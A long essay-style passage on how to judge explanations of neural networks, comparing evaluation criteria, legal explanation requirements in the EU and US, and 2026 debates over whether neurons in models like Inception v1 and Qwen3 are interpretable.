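*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, proposes five dimensions for judging explanations. Attribution faithfulness means that the importance a method assigns to a component matches the effect of intervening on it. Causal validity means that the components are necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and specific to it. Both test whether a claim about the mechanism is true, so they are two parts of faithfulness. The other three dimensions are completeness,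 stability and human interpretability.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) takes its criteria from the philosophy of science, which has long studied how to choose between rival theories. The table shows roughly how the four schemes correspond.

| Criterion | Nauta and colleagues | Subhash and colleagues | Ayonrinde and Jaburi | Barez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Correctness | Faithfulness | Causal-mechanistic validity, accuracy | Attribution faithfulness, causal validity |
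| Coverage | Completeness | None | Unification, fruitfulness | Completeness |
| Stability | Consistency, continuity | Robustness | None | Stability |
| Simplicity | Compactness, covariate complexity | Compactness | Simplicity | None |
| Usefulness | Context | Outside the scheme | Part of fruitfulness | Human interpretability |
| Agreement with earlier beliefs | Coherence | None | Prior probability | None |
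| Equal quality across groups | None | Homogeneity | None | None |

Faithfulness is the only criterion that all four schemes list separately, and it is also common in the wider literature. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) lists 30 earlier reviews and gives the criteria used in 16 of them. Fourteen of the 16 include faithfulness, fidelity or correctness, ten include some form of stability, and nine some form of simplicity. Only two name randomisation tests, although heat maps have failed those tests badly. Usefulness is also rare, but most of these reviews deliberately focused on tests that don't involve people.

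The result changes when reviews also consider users. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (2022) compared fifteen surveys and found four commonly accepted groups of criteria: performance, appropriate trust, explanation satisfaction and fidelity, the only one that concerns whether the explanation is true.

### Ranking the criteria

Nauta and colleagues do not rank the criteria in their checklist, and Subhash and colleagues expect the ranking to depend on the context. Barez and colleagues say that no single dimension suffices and that a strong method should do well on all five. That is reasonable for a method that claims to find the whole mechanism, but too strict for a partial explanation. Barez and colleagues' necessity score is the share of performance the model loses without a set of components, and their sufficiency score is the share it keeps with only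 that set active. In the earlier network where either neuron A or neuron B is enough, the true claim "A is enough" scores 1 on sufficiency but 0 on necessity.

Their specificity score shows why it's hard to set a pass mark. The score is the effect that removing the components has on the behaviour in question, divided by the total effect on that behaviour and a chosen set of others. Suppose ablating the bank's job-change neuron moves the scores of recent job changers by 8 points and those of two comparison groups by 1 point each. Specificity is then 8/10, or 0.8. With twenty comparison groups that each move by 1 point, it falls to 8/28, or 0.29, although the neuron hasn't changed.

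Ayonrinde and Jaburi rank their criteria. They start from a case in which two research teams produced apparently valid but incompatible explanations of the same model on the same task. In their view, a valid explanation must be about the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace a chain of causes and make predictions that could fail. When comparing valid explanations, they give the most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary.

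A fruitful explanation makes data that its authors did not have likely. To define "hard to vary", let $P(x \mid E)$ be the probability that explanation $E$ gives to the data it was built on, and $k(E)$ its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would increase

$$\log P(x \mid E) - k(E)$$

If we measure both terms in bits, a clause that takes 12 bits to write down is worth adding only if it makes the data more than $2^{12}$, or 4,096, times as probable. This penalises an explanation that holds up only because its supporters keep adding exceptions.

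Ayonrinde and Jaburi claim that such virtues are signs of truth, but this is doubtful for simplicity in a network with spare parts, since the circuit with A alone is simpler than the true account, which includes B. Simplicity is safer for choosing between explanations that have already passed the same interventions. Researchers still have to say what they mean by it. An explanation with three features that each take a page to describe has fewer parts than one with ten features that each take a word, but it is much longer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that different measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently, and call the choice of measure an open question.

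### Three conflicts

Faithfulness often conflicts with simplicity. Suppose a rule with two conditions gives the same decision as the bank's network for 90% of applicants, and a rule with fifteen conditions does so for 99%. Neither is better on both criteria. A rule with twelve conditions that agrees with the network for only 88% of applicants is worse than the two-condition rule on both, so the bank can discard it. The explanations that remain after such comparisons form a Pareto frontier.

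Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), say that some measures would not rate the alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" as highly accurate, because it doesn't explain why forecasters issued the warning. But the alert contains nothing false. It covers very little, which is what people need when they have to act quickly. As in the reply to Rudin, much of the conflict disappears if an explanation may cover less.

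In a method called compact proofs, researchers turn an explanation into a program that proves a lower limit on a model's accuracy. A better explanation can sometimes both raise this limit and reduce the computation needed to prove it. Running the model on every possible input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. A faithful account of the mechanism lets researchers prove a limit close to the exact accuracy with less computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider this a promising way to judge explanations, though nobody yet knows how to get informative limits for much larger models.

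Simplicity can also conflict with coverage of new inputs. Suppose all of last year's applicants had steady salaries, and the rule "two or more late payments lead to rejection" matched every decision. A longer rule adds "or an income that varies by more than half from month to month". Both rules fit all of last year's data, so the short one is better on simplicity. This year the bank accepts self-employed applicants, and the short rule fails for many of them. An engineer could not have discovered this from last year's records, but could have tried invented applicants with irregular incomes. In other cases, simplicity helps with new inputs, because a simple rule is less likely to fit coincidences in the old data.

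Stability can conflict with sensitivity to real changes in the model. Suppose an applicant's postcode has lowered her score by 12 points in every monthly version of a bank's network, and the bank then retrains the network to ignore postcodes. If the bank averages its attributions over the last twelve versions, it will report a penalty of 11 points when the true figure is zero. Explaining only the newest version avoids this error, but a single run is more affected by randomness. If random choices in the explanation method typically shift each result by 3 points, averaging twelve results reduces the typical shift to about 0.9. The bank should run the method twelve times on the newest version and average the results, which removes much of the randomness without mixing in old models.

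Barez and colleagues list agreement between checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, as a measure of stability. But if the model learned something between two checkpoints, a faithful explanation should change, so this measure can count against it.

### Why one weighted score hides the conflicts

A developer who wants to rank methods could score each criterion from 0 to 1 and take an average. Consider a heat map that is the same for every input and an attribution that follows the network closely but changes abruptly:

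| Explanation | Faithfulness | Stability | Simplicity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant heat map | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Changeable attribution | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

The useless heat map scores highest because its stability and simplicity make up for its complete lack of faithfulness. Multiplying the scores would prevent this, but the product still wouldn't show which criterion was low.

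Changing the weights doesn't always help either. Suppose one explanation scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for simplicity, another scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.45 on both. If faithfulness has weight $w$ and simplicity has weight $1-w$, their weighted scores are $w$, $1-w$ and 0.45. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is always at least 0.5, so the third explanation never ranks first. Yet it may be the only one that a loan officer can both understand and rely on to some extent.

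Adding criteria together makes sense when they have a common unit, as fit and complexity do when we measure both in bits, but we have no comparable way to convert between a correlation, a Jaccard index and a loan officer's accuracy. Barez and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report all five dimensions, along with failures and comparisons with baselines. Someone choosing a method can then set a minimum for each criterion that matters and compare only the methods that meet every minimum. These minimums still need a justification, and Barez and colleagues admit that they may be arbitrary until there is evidence to calibrate them.

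### Whether faithfulness comes first

Phillips and colleagues write that an explanation has to be both accurate and meaningful to be useful. In one of their examples, an AI system tells a face examiner which parts of two faces to compare, and an inaccurate explanation could lead the examiner to a wrong decision. On this view, faithfulness is a precondition for everything else. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take a similar view of mechanistic explanations. For them, an explanation's other virtues count only if it is about real causes inside the network.

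Supporters of the pragmatic approach to interpretability start from a measurable task and care about faithfulness only as far as the task requires it. Subhash and colleagues also judge explanations ultimately by how well they help users with their task. They value faithfulness and compactness as easy-to-check signs of whether an explanation is worth testing on people.

Another view is that the purpose of an explanation determines how much usefulness and faithfulness it needs, and what kind. Subhash and colleagues compare a patient who wants to reduce her risk of heart disease with a scientist studying how proteins interact. The patient will act on the explanation, so she needs a short list in which every item makes a difference. The scientist may prefer a longer list that leaves nothing out, because she can discard false leads. Shanklin and colleagues take this view of faithfulness measures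 for attributions.

An explanation can be useful on a given occasion without being faithful. Suppose a doctor uses a network to check a diagnosis of pneumonia, and the heat map highlights a shadow on the lung although the network relied on the scanner's printed label. If she looks at the shadow and recognises pneumonia, the map has helped her despite being unfaithful. But if the hospital then moves the scanner to a ward with healthier patients, the label no longer indicates pneumonia and the network becomes less accurate, while the map still highlights the lungs. An earlier trial in which the map helped doctors would not have revealed this risk. The doctor can put usefulness first while conditions stay as they were in the trial, but she needs to know whether the map is faithful to judge whether the benefit will last.

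An engineer looking for a bug can tolerate many false claims because she can test each one. Suppose there are 200 possible causes, only one of them real, and each takes an hour to test. Testing them in random order takes about 100 hours on average. Now suppose an explanation method lists ten candidates, and the list contains the real cause half the time. Testing those ten first reduces the average to about 56 hours, even though at least nine of them are always wrong. If faithfulness were a precondition, she would have to reject this method. Usefulness is a better criterion for deciding whether to use it, but before she repairs the network she needs a faithful answer about the cause, which she gets from her own tests.

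For a scientist who wants to know what algorithm a network runs, faithfulness is the goal. A description that predicts every output but gets the steps wrong does not answer her question, though it may be very useful to someone else. She also needs tests that distinguish between rival mechanisms, which the doctor can usually do without. The scientist who studies proteins wants to learn about the world and uses the network only as a source of ideas. A faithful explanation is not enough for her, since the network may rely on a measurement only to correct another one. She has to confirm any ideas she gets from it in the laboratory.

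The view that an explanation's purpose determines which criteria are necessary fits these cases best. But anyone whose explanation fails a test can say afterwards that it had another purpose, so the purpose and the minimum standards must be fixed before the test. Every case also requires a comparison with chance. The doctor's trial should include random heat maps, the engineer should compare her list with ten suspects drawn at random, and the scientist should run her search on a network with random weights.

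### What official standards require

The NIST report sets out four principles for AI systems that are meant to be explainable:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended audience understands them.
- Explanation accuracy: they correctly reflect how the system produced the output.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough.

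Phillips and colleagues separate explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, so a system can make the wrong decision about a loan and still explain that decision correctly. Their knowledge limits principle concerns the system more than the explanation. For example, a program that identifies birds should decline to name a species when given a picture of an apple. Stability is not one of their principles. They deliberately allow for different measures of explanation accuracy, and they mention a confidence threshold inside the system without specifying what it should be.

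Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The explanation can therefore be partial, but people must be able to understand it. The article doesn't explicitly mention faithfulness, though a false account could hardly explain the system's role.

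The date from which people can use this right has become less clear. The act generally applies from 2 August 2026, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus, left that date unchanged. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives a new date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring. Article 86 covers only decisions based on Annex III systems, so the cautious reading is that a rejected loan applicant can rely on it from 2 December 2027, even if the article formally kept the earlier date.

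A similar right already exists under EU data protection law. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The explanation of such a decision must enable the person to understand and challenge it, according to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The judgment, as datenschutz-notizen quotes it, requires a concise and intelligible account of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data.

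The word "actually" requires the explanation to be faithful, "concise" and "intelligible" require it to be simple, and the ability to challenge the decision is a form of usefulness. The company does not have to disclose its algorithm. According to Data Protection Hub's summary, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, an authority or court can examine the material in private if the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret. The Court also suggested telling people how much different personal data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

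| Criterion | NIST principles | Article 86 | Dun & Bradstreet Austria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Explicit | Implied at most | Explicit |
| Understandable to the recipient | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit |
| Usefulness for a stated task | Depends on the context | Not stated | Understanding and challenging the decision |
| Stability | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Measurable threshold | None | None | None |

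American credit law also requires lenders to give accurate reasons for rejecting an applicant, but it doesn't prescribe a method for finding them. Suppose the bank checks its notices to 1,000 rejected applicants and finds that the stated reasons are right in 930 cases. None of these rules specifies whether 93% is good enough, or which of the competing measures of faithfulness the bank should have used to decide whether a reason was right.

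## Whether deep networks are still black boxes

The bank could give every rejected applicant accurate reasons, and its engineers could still call the network a black box. Whether the engineers are right depends partly on which complaint they mean by that and partly on what researchers have learned about such networks. People give three answers to the question of whether deep networks are still black boxes, and these are easier to judge with their premises written out.

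### The argument for keeping the label

1. Existing explanations of large networks cover only selected behaviours.
2. What they leave out can decide the cases that matter most.
3. A system is a black box to anyone who cannot say how it reaches its outputs in those cases.
4. Large networks are therefore still black boxes.

The claim about coverage fits the published record. Ameisen and colleagues' attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center is much more pessimistic. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, he wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Such a figure depends on what is counted. Ten thousand connections out of a hundred million are 0.01% of a network, but if the model uses them in every sentence,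 they account for far more than 0.01% of its behavior. Coverage could grow quickly now that language models can write descriptions of neurons.

It is possible to bound how much the unexplained part of a network affects its decisions. Suppose the engineer has proved that the part of the bank's network she can't explain never moves a score by more than 5 points. If the pass mark is 60, that part can't change the decision for anyone whose explained score is below 55 or above 65. Nobody has a bound like this for a large language model. The behaviour that worries auditors may also be rare. If a model causes harm in one conversation in a million, an explanation that misses the harm can still be right about 99.9999% of conversations.

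The standard in the third premise may be too strict. Creel's climate models, with their years of patches, would fail it, and so would much other software. Someone who defends the label "black box" can apply it to those systems too, but then it no longer distinguishes a network nobody has studied from one that researchers have studied for years.

### The argument for dropping it

1. To call a system a black box is to say that people know only its inputs and outputs.
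2. Researchers can read and label the internal states of deep networks.
3. They can also change those states and predict how the output will change.
4. Deep networks are therefore no longer black boxes.

Under this definition, a network was never a black box to anyone who had the model file, because engineers could always print its activations. The definition makes it easy to conclude that networks aren't black boxes, but it doesn't address the complaint of most people who use the term, which was that nobody knew what the activations meant. It also doesn't specify how much of a network must be understood, so understanding a single neuron well would be enough for the whole network to stop counting as a black box.

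Labels by themselves are weak evidence of understanding. Heap and colleagues got good description scores for features of networks with random weights, which contained nothing learned from training.

Interventions are better evidence because they can show that a prediction is wrong. Ameisen and colleagues, for example, did not get the effect they predicted on a simple sum. Researchers can predict the effects of many particular changes to particular models, but nobody can yet choose an arbitrary internal state of a large model and expect to predict what changing it will do.

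### The argument for replacing it

1. Opacity is relative to a person, a question and a level of description.
2. The same person can answer some questions about a network and not others.
3. A statement of which questions have answers is more informative than a single label.
4. People should therefore replace the label with such a statement.

Alvarado denies that all opacity comes from an agent's limitations, and some of it may be the same for everybody. Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, has said that a large fraction of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter" (quoted in Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional). If Olah is right, asking to whom a network is opaque tells us little about that fraction, though it would still matter which questions depend on it.

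A more serious difficulty is that the answer to one question may depend on the answers to others. An engineer may think she knows how late payments affect a network's scores, then find a mechanism that reverses the effect for some applicants. Her answer depended partly on parts of the network she hadn't studied. She can deal with this by stating which inputs she tested her answer on.

The label "black box" is also useful in practice because it is a short warning that puts the burden of proof on the network's owner. A long statement written by the owner can bury the important gap, so it has to include what nobody understands. The bank's engineer might write that each late payment lowers the score by about 9 points for salaried applicants, that a certain neuron responds to recent job changes but she doesn't know which later neurons use it, and that she has not tested the network on self-employed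 people. Any of the three could matter to a particular applicant, who could not learn which from the label "black box".

The third argument is the best, but it should be qualified by a point from the first, that a small unexplained part can have large effects. The third argument also makes the question partly empirical, and researchers reported much new evidence in autumn 2026.

### The cat-and-car neuron

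Inception v1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014, has a neuron called 4e:55 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In 2020, Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues presented it as a clear case of a polysemantic neuron. Cammarata withdrew that reading on 15 October 2026 in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape.

A cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle both have this shape. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that the neuron also responds to a bullet train's nose and a pool table's corner, and that round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron does not fire for a dobermann's face. These examples favour the new label, because a cat-and-car neuron would not be expected to respond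 to a pool table.

Cammarata first wrote that the neuron was "not a cat and car neuron", in a passage quoted by the newsletter thezvi. In a more cautious revision of 30 October, as Head Topics reports it, the neuron does detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. An experiment could distinguish between these claims. If a plain V on a white background activates the neuron as strongly as a cat does, "V shape" is a sufficient label. If only certain V-shaped objects do, a correct label has to name them.

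Cammarata argues more broadly that training groups related things together, by a process he calls recursive generalisation. A neuron starts by detecting one pattern, then comes to detect patterns related to it, and then patterns related to those. In his example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think they were unrelated.

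The rival explanation is superposition, in which a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated things. In the circuit that introduced this idea, a car feature spread into a set of dog neurons, apparently so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he never saw a second example. He also retrained Inception v1 with architectural improvements from later models, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the last layer's neurons had been interpretable before, and he now finds 99–100% of them easy to interpret. In versions that differed in size by a factor of 300, the smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general, and did not mix unrelated things.

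The result about size is his best evidence, because superposition predicts more mixing when there is less room, but it depends on his own judgement of what is easy to interpret. Even if he is right about the cause, a neuron could still respond to several features. Barez and colleagues point out that observing polysemantic neurons does not establish superposition, and cite work in which such neurons arose even though the network had at least as many neurons as features.

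### Why 1.7% and 90% are not comparable

Cammarata gives preliminary figures from an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. He counts each neuron as two poles, one for strongly positive activations and one for strongly negative ones, because the two may mean different things. Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and he did not yet understand 2–4%.

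Many reports set the 90% beside a figure of 1.7% from 2023, when Cammarata worked at OpenAI. That project used automated descriptions to interpret the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much older model, and 1.7% was the result by its most generous measure. Hindustan Times reports a third number that makes the comparison easier to assess:

| Model | Year of audit | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
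| GPT-2 XL | 2023 | 1.7% | Neurons interpretable by an automated measure |
| GPT-2 XL | 2026 | About 70% of 500 sampled | Neurons with one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | About 90% | Poles with one main job |

GPT-2 XL did not change between the two audits, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools and a different standard. Nobody has published how much each contributed.

The remaining difference between 70% and 90% could reflect a better model, but the unit being counted may also have changed. If 90% of poles are clean and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons are clean at both poles. Those neurons might also have two unrelated functions, one at each pole. For a sample of 500, random error is about ±4 percentage points.

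Cammarata acknowledges in a footnote that these numbers are rough, because the share depends on how many weak activations the auditor counts and what she regards as one thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also activates weakly on stories of other voyages and steam engines. He says he included a figure because early readers felt lost without one, and that it should serve only as a rough guide. The newsletter thezvi, which calls the essay good work, also warns that 1.7% and 90% are not a like-for-like comparison.

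### Objections to the essay and Cammarata's replies

Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that the essay amounts to little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*. An observer quoted by thezvi noticed that the people most excited about the essay worked at OpenAI but not on interpretability, while interpretability researchers tended to think it was fine.

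The looseness matters because people are good at finding something that a set of examples has in common. Ball illustrates Cammarata's idea with an invented neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, which seem unrelated until one learns that Italy makes them all. But Italy makes so many things that this could easily be a coincidence. Suppose a researcher considers 1,000 possible descriptions, each with an even chance of fitting any given example by accident. The chance that a particular description fits ten examples is $1/2^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024, so we should expect about one of the 1,000 to fit all ten even if the neuron is an arbitrary mixture.

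Some of Cammarata's examples leave much less room for imagination. One neuron in a frontier language model responded mostly to "pr" but also to web addresses written in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. When he decoded the addresses, they contained "pr" words. Decoding Base64 is mechanical, so anyone who repeats it will get the same result.

He replies to the charge of looseness, in effect, that counting meanings is the wrong approach. He now thinks of a neuron as controlling the flow of information through the network, so it is more useful to ask what it lets through and what it keeps out. He writes that polysemanticity is often a claim about the observer, who has not yet found a good explanation. The Base64 example shows that this is sometimes true. As a general rule, though, it would make the theory impossible to refute, because any neuron that still looked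 like a mixture could count as not yet understood. A useful version would state when the auditor should record a failure, by setting either a limit on the search or a minimum accuracy for predicting new activity.

He has also conceded that some people took his claims too far. According to *Media Monitor*, he said the good news is not a full solution and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

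### The technical paper

On 10 November 2026, Goodfire published the promised companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its blocks of neurons for each token. Because the essay used a different model, the paper doesn't directly check the 90% figure, but it replaces the count of jobs with tests that could have failed.

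To find out how much weak activations matter, the team ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each run, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss started at 2.0, it would rise to 2.058, which means the model would give the correct next token about 5.6% less probability on average. The average doesn't show how the increase is spread across tokens. The loss would also rise by 2.9% if it doubled on 2.9% of tokens and stayed the same on the rest.

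They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had only one mode or one that mattered much more than the others. A neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, which is more moderate than the essay's title.

Finally, research agents (language models that run experiments) wrote a description of each neuron, and the team tested whether the descriptions predict anything:

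- Given a description, a second model could tell whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternatives were random texts.
- Activity simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that was restorable.
- Texts written from the descriptions made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

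These results largely answer the worry that labels fit by accident, since a description like "made in Italy" would do badly on new passages if the neuron responded to a mixture of things. But random texts are easy to rule out, and a harder test for the Colorado neuron would use passages about Utah. Accuracy also means less when a neuron is rarely active. If it fires in one passage in 1,000 and the judge correctly classifies 95% of both active and inactive passages, fewer than 2% of the passages the judge picks will activate the neuron. The 73% is a share of the damage that the best possible repair would undo. If ablation raises the loss by 0.10 and that repair would undo 0.08, the simulation undoes 0.058, or 58% of the total damage.

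### What a neuron adds to the output

Descriptions of neurons usually state what makes them fire, which can be the wrong thing to describe. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look instead at what a neuron contributes to the model's output. They found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the token "John" both when the prompt concerns a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by its inputs, the neuron seems to mix computer security with the Bible, and an automated description of when it fires doesn't mention the name.

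In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This supports Cammarata, though a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts at different times. Moving outputs to other layers also showed that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

Aryaman Arora and colleagues had already shown in January 2026, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that individual neurons can be good building blocks for circuits. Researchers had mostly built circuits from sparse autoencoder features, assuming that circuits made of neurons would need too many of them. The team found that neurons are as sparse a basis as those features, and used this to trace circuits from input to output with gradients. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports that their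 neuron circuits for subject–verb agreement were about as small and as faithful as those made from autoencoder features.

Neurons are a more stable unit of analysis, because two sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds can produce different features, while the network's neurons stay the same. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined transcoders, which replace blocks of neurons when researchers build attribution graphs, and found that many of their features are essentially single neurons. The other features varied with the training seed, but they represented many interpretable concepts that no single neuron did. A researcher who looked only at neurons would miss those concepts.

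### Which tests a neuron's label has passed

The new studies concern some of the criteria for a good explanation much more than others.

| Criterion | Evidence for labels on neurons | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to what makes a neuron fire | Descriptions detect and simulate its activity | Near misses and weak activations |
| Faithfulness to what a neuron does | Ablation, traced modes, measured contributions to the output | Effects that depend on several neurons together |
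| Better fit than chance | Comparison with random directions in the same network | Whether labels for a network with random weights would do as well |
| Stability | The neurons stay the same from one analysis to the next | Whether another agent or data set leads to the same label |
| Identifiability | Some labels predict cases that a rival label does not | Whether "V shape" or "V-shaped objects" is right |
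| Usefulness | None of these figures measures it | Whether labels help auditors find faults that prompting misses |

A comparison with random directions can show that neurons are better units than arbitrary mixtures of them, but it can't show that training produced what the label describes. A stable neuron can also still get different labels. Shone and Dunlap cite earlier work in which the explanation of a neuron changed with the data set researchers used to study it.

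Labels have described neurons most faithfully when the neurons are strongly active. Tigges and colleagues find that the more strongly a neuron fires, the more the model depends on it and the better they can describe it. Readers should therefore treat their labels as claims about strong activity only.

### Knowing the parts, knowing how they combine, and predicting

Suppose the bank's engineer has a correct label for every neuron. One neuron detects a recent job change and another a short credit history. She can't tell from the labels that the network takes 30 points off when both are active and nothing when only one is, but she can find this out by tracing what later neurons do with the two signals. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs, not counting larger groups.

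Nanda's main worry, according to the Hindustan Times, is that researchers may be able to make sense of some of what a neuron does, but it is hard to guarantee a complete picture. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. The example is deliberately silly, but the labels "pointed objects" and "socks" don't rule it out.

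Cammarata expects the problem to get easier as researchers label more of the network, because each explanation constrains the ones around it, as in a crossword. That is plausible for neurons that feed directly into one another, but facts are a harder case. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally stood for related concepts that a person could understand, but none of them held the fact by itself. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) adds that neurons, circuits and whole populations of neurons offer compatible descriptions of a computation at different scales. Some mechanisms may be simple only as patterns across many units, in which case labeling each unit correctly would not help much.

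The July 2026 work by Gurnee and colleagues on verbalisable representations, which are internal states that a model can put into words, also mainly concerns what the parts represent. If a model can report a state, people may be able to read it more easily, but they would still have to intervene on it to learn which later steps use it.

A correct account of a network's parts doesn't guarantee that someone can predict its behaviour on new inputs. An engineer who knows how the two signals combine for salaried applicants can't assume that the job-change neuron treats a freelancer's monthly contracts in the same way. People can also sometimes predict a system's behaviour without knowing its parts, so successful prediction doesn't prove that they understand the mechanism. Credit-seekers, for example, have long known how to raise their scores without seeing the model.

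A direct test would be to give one group of people the labels and circuits of a network, and another group only its past inputs and outputs. Both groups would then predict what the network will do on inputs unlike any they had seen, including some where it behaves badly. If the first group did clearly better, knowing the labels and circuits would help answer the questions that make people call networks black boxes. The descriptions in Tigges and colleagues' paper predict the activity of single neurons well, but predicting the behaviour of the whole model is much harder.

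On this evidence, the claim that researchers can read and label internal states is considerably stronger than it was at the start of 2026, at least for strong activations in a few open models. The claim that the unexplained parts of a network can determine its behavior in important cases is almost as strong as it was then. Engineers can now say a lot about what a neuron responds to and something about how neurons work together on selected tasks, but they still can't say much about what a large model will do in untested situations.

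Horvitz and West warned in June 2026 that understanding is falling behind capability, and the new results don't refute them. Suppose researchers can explain 1,000 of a model's 10,000 mechanisms, and later 10,000 of its successor's million. They can explain ten times as many mechanisms, but the share they can explain has fallen from 10% to 1%. Cammarata thinks that size also helps, because larger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise, and that software agents can do much of the labelling. He may be right about labelling individual neurons, but the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of neurons, so it would take a different argument to show that size also helps researchers explain how neurons work together.
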